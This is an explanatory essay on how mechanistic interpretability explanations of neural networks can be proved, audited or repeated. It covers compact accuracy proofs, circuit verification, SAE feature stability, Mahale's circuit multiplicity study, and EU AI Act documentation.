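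A forecast is hardest to make from the question alone, easier with the network's activations, and easiest with its answer, so researchers should report which of these the predictor was given. They should also compare the mechanistic forecast with simpler methods that get the same information and the same examples to learn from. One of these methods should be a rule guessed from the model's past errors, such as "it drops the carry" for Model A in the addition example. If that rule predicts the new answers just as well, the test gives no reason to prefer the mechanistic account.

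## Can a mechanistic explanation be proved or audited to a fixed standard?

A successful prediction supports an explanation only for the inputs someone tested. An auditor may want a mathematical guarantee that covers every input in a stated range, or a procedure that leads any competent analyst to the same conclusion. Researchers have proved guarantees for small networks, for parts of larger ones, and for networks they rebuilt for the purpose. The largest test of whether analysts agree gave poor results.

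### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Nobody could do the same for a language model, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

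Each proof consists of a calculation and a mathematical argument. The calculation takes a network's weights and returns a number, b. The argument shows that, for any network with this architecture, b is never higher than the network's accuracy over all inputs. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by how close b is to the true accuracy. A calculation that always returns 0 gives a valid and very short proof, but it is useless because accuracy can never be below 0.

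Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter calculation possible. Each network's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues prove that such a network must be right on a complicated input if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the input 12, 40, 25, 7, the simpler inputs contain 40, end in 7 and use at most one of 12 and 25. The calculation therefore has to cover only a few versions of each of the about 87,000 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and one other.

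Even shorter proofs avoid checking every possible third number. They group all the numbers well below the largest, assume that the head copies whichever of them would harm the output most, and count the input as an error if the network could then be wrong.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
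| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without matching up shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how much one piece of understanding can add. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10, and another part subtracts y, give or take 0.5. The total can never fall below −0.5. But if we take the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 from the first and −10.5 from the second, so we can prove only that the total is at least −10.5. This treats y as though it could be 0 and 10 at once. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can cancel the two terms first and prove the limit of −0.5.

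Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation with the worst possible replacements, so a good result can't depend on replacements that happened to suit the explanation. They also found that when a proof treated attention as depending only on a number's size, the guarantee was tighter for networks in which this was closer to true. The relationship was moderate even in the clearest case (R² = 0.41).

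### Why small errors accumulate

Worst-case reasoning becomes expensive when a network has many steps. If nobody knows how the unexplained errors combine, the proof has to assume that they all push in the same harmful direction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general form of the problem:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error at that layer

Here K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 3 and each layer adds an error of at most 0.1. The limit on the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, and 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 after the next four. If the right answer scores 2 higher than the next one, the proof can't guarantee the right answer from the fourth layer on, even if the actual errors mostly cancel and their total never exceeds 0.1.

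Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in networks with only one layer. They separately approximated each of the matrices that are multiplied together to compute attention. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices first avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

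A second obstacle is that people have had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which learns one set of features to describe the activations of many layers. The method gives a meaningful bound within one layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

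Progress has been clearer on smaller problems. According to the same paper, a more detailed account of networks that learned group multiplication gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. That supports the basic idea, but these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

### What the proof is about

A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of accuracy. Its argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken account of how the model works can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. A strong guarantee does not show that the account is correct, because running the model on every input gives the strongest guarantee without using any account. A weak guarantee may also reflect the prover's lack of skill, since the same account can lead to proofs of different quality.

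*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal account, using the proof's tightness to measure the account's accuracy and the proof's length to measure its simplicity. This seems reasonable for comparing two accounts of one network if people have worked equally hard on both proofs. Setting a single pass mark for all models would be much harder.

Other researchers prove claims about the circuit itself. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits whose output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's for every input in a small region around each example. They also prove a separate guarantee that covers every value the activations outside the circuit could take in such a region. In their experiments on vision models, circuits found by ordinary sampling methods could become unfaithful after a tiny change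 to the image.

Proving that a circuit matches a network on every possible input does not show that it is the only circuit that does. One of their examples, a network with six components, has two separate circuits that each match it on every input, like the hand-made XOR network described earlier. Proving both matches would not show which circuit to call the mechanism.

### Guarantees for larger models

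In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but had to change the model first. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double quote mark. Somani removed a standard rescaling step that is hard to handle in proofs, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. The final circuit has three connections. Software confirmed that it gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that deleting any one connection changed the answer on 640 of them.

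These results apply only to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts. Somani states both limits and reports a counterexample outside the list. A second task, choosing the right closing bracket, calls for the same general algorithm with different characters, but its circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads. In earlier tests on a very small model, ordinary retraining restored performance by bypassing the installed program, so an engineer who builds in a mechanism still has to check that the network uses it.

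Many explanations of unmodified language models depend on sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which imitate part of a model using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether these features stay the same when a prompt is paraphrased. In one example, the leading features represented "culture" as something grown from a pathogen. After a small change in wording, they represented it as workplace culture, so an auditor reading only the labels might have approved a dangerous request.

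Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the imitation departs from GPT-2 at each layer, though the limits were looser in later layers. For an autoencoder at layer 6, a new training method tightened the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 under paraphrase. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the smallest paraphrases. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because current software cannot follow the full range of paraphrases through the whole model.

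*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to attention patterns in pretrained transformers, over small changes to the input. It describes two heads that both seem perfect on the original task. A common measure of importance ranks the wrong one higher, and removing the other reduces accuracy once the inputs change slightly. A guarantee over a neighbourhood of inputs can catch that error, but an open-ended capability covers far more than small neighbourhoods of known examples.

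### Whether a second analyst would agree

An audit can be useful without a proof if different auditors reach the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits that explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Mahale varied the search method, ablation, altered prompts, score, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale made the plan and pass marks public before the main run.

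The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule, so 7,561 produced a claim. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short claim about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involved (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of combinations that give different claims. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. The study's flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum with nine different claims is about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and is nearly the opposite claim about the same model and task.

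| What Mahale held fixed or removed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same score for evaluating circuits | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Circuit size left out of the claim and held fixed | 27.1% |

Holding the score fixed reduced disagreement more than holding any other setting fixed, but most pairs still disagreed. Even the 27.1% figure makes the method look more consistent than it is, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections. Those circuits all gave the same claim, since a circuit that large touches nearly every component. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

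The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. When Mahale held size fixed, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits led to different claims, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. With all sizes pooled, random circuits looked more consistent than discovered ones, with different claims in 67.7% of pairs, but that figure includes large random circuits, which always led to the same claim. So the search methods do better than random selection, but not well enough to make analysts agree.

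Mahale found that two circuits usually got about the same number of prompts right, but they succeeded on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the circuits differ in what they do as well as in how they look. However, the smallest circuits, which made up a third of the claims, were right on only about half the prompts, no better than guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably reject them, so the study may overstate how often careful analysts would disagree.

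The mix of surviving combinations also affects the result. One of the four scores rejected almost no circuits, while another rejected 78%, so about half of all the claims came from the first. The study also has only one author and covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a slightly larger model, but has not yet run it.

### An acceptance rule

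Mahale proposes that a claim should count as fit to file only if enough defensible analyses support it. If π* is the share of analyses that give the commonest claim and α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the rule is

π* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. For the IOI claim, 41.1% agreed. Whoever files a claim must also list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into claims. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which settings are correct.

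This is a sensible test of repeatability, but vague claims could pass it too easily. Mahale's simplest statement for a member of the public had only two possible versions, and 72.9% of the analyses agreed on one of them. A statement with only one possible version would always pass. A company could also list only settings that favour its claim, and every method on the list could share the same bias. The rule would work better if it also required a minimum level of detail and an outside check of the settings.

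### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale presents the claims as material for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help the organisations using a system interpret its outputs. The page doesn't mention circuits or require an account of a model's internal mechanism. A provider could probably describe the general logic without any interpretability research.

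The duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

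Mahale's results therefore matter if a company chooses to support its documentation with a circuit, but they do not show that companies will be unable to comply with the Act. Annex IV also requires details of testing procedures and metrics, and signed and dated test reports. A company could record in this material how much its circuit claim depends on the settings.

### Stating the assumptions

Two analysts may agree because they share an assumption that neither has tested. In May 2026, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argued in *Position* (not Joshi and colleagues' conference paper with the same short title) that researchers who make causal claims should have to state their identification assumptions. These are the conditions under which a result supports one causal claim over its rivals. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway.

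Two people coded 30 interpretability papers for Lin and Liu, and neither found a section devoted to identification assumptions in any of them. They judged that the researchers had used a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of those assumptions in 19 papers on a strict reading and 26 on a looser one.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. Lin and Liu also searched the main text of ten papers and again found no dedicated section, but six partly discussed their assumptions. Only one person coded those ten. In the larger audit, the coders agreed only weakly about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

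Lin and Liu want researchers to say in a paper's abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The paper should then list its assumptions, test or challenge each core one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For the IOI circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching activates no others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The example is a little unfair, since Wang and colleagues had tested for completeness and discovered the backup heads themselves. Still, a numbered list of assumptions would have helped readers see which tests addressed which assumption.

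A third paper with the short title *Position*, on scientific discovery, suggests attaching a brief "mechanism card" to each explanation that lists its assumptions. If the evidence cannot single out one explanation, researchers should report all those that remain. Either requirement could turn into boilerplate, though asking for an experiment that could prove each assumption wrong would make that harder.

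### An evidence file for one claim

An evidence file could bring these requirements together. One example of a claim it could cover is that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by storing a carry in the two-dimensional subspace that Sutter and colleagues found at layer 20. The file should begin with the exact version of the model, the kinds of sums covered and three assumptions: that the map doesn't itself create the carry variable, that the model uses this subspace, and that no second copy of the carry takes over when an experimenter removes the first. Six items of evidence would follow.

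| Item | Error it catches | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained-network control | The map does the work instead of the network | A copy with random weights scores nearly as well |
| Restricted maps | The match depends on the map's flexibility | Only the more flexible maps succeed |
| Necessity test | The network doesn't use the matched variable | Addition survives without the subspace |
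| Rival hypotheses | The method would confirm almost anything | False accounts match equally well |
| Held-out prediction | The account fits only the sums used to find it | Its forecasts fail on longer sums |
| Repeat analysis | The conclusion depends on one analyst's choices | Other defensible settings give another claim |

For the untrained-network control, the analyst repeats the whole search on a copy of Llama with random weights, using the same number of training examples. A low score on this copy would show that the match depends on something Llama learned. It would not rule out a parasite feature, because training may have created both directions that the map combines.

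**Restricted maps.** The analyst should start with rotations, then report the score for each more flexible kind of map. Rotations failed to find the carry, but Sutter and colleagues' more flexible linear map found it. The failure with rotations doesn't refute the claim, since Llama could store a carry in a form that rotations miss, but it makes the remaining items more important.

In the necessity test, Llama added almost as well without the subspace. To see how large a drop the test can detect, the analyst should also remove something the model clearly needs, such as its representation of one of the two numbers. The analyst should remove components in groups as well as one at a time. In Hadad and colleagues' six-component network, one three-part circuit fails if any single part is missing but works perfectly when two of the parts are removed together.

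The same kind of map could change the answer by amounts unrelated to carrying, so its success with 10 is weak evidence. The file should also include a plausible rival explanation, for example that Llama estimates the size of the total and works out the last digit separately. That explanation has no carry to remove, so it fits the necessity result at least as well as the carrying explanation does.

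In a held-out prediction test, the analyst fixes the map and then writes down forecasts for three-digit sums, such as 247 + 158 = 405. If the subspace holds the carry from the units, setting it to "no carry" should give 395. If the change only turns the tens digit back by one, from 0 to 9, the answer should be 495. A feature that lowers the whole answer by 10 without representing the carry would also give 395, so the analyst needs another forecast. The analyst could predict that when Llama is off by exactly 10 without intervention, the subspace will hold the wrong carry.

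In a repeat analysis, a second analyst receives the claim and the model, but chooses the layer, prompts, ablation and random seed from a published list. The analyst then reports how many of the possible combinations support the claim. Under Mahale's rule with a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations would have to support it.

On the results so far, the claim does badly against the rival hypotheses and probably on the necessity test. At most, the file could record that an experimenter can change Llama's answer by 10 by intervening on this subspace, not that Llama uses the subspace to carry when adding.
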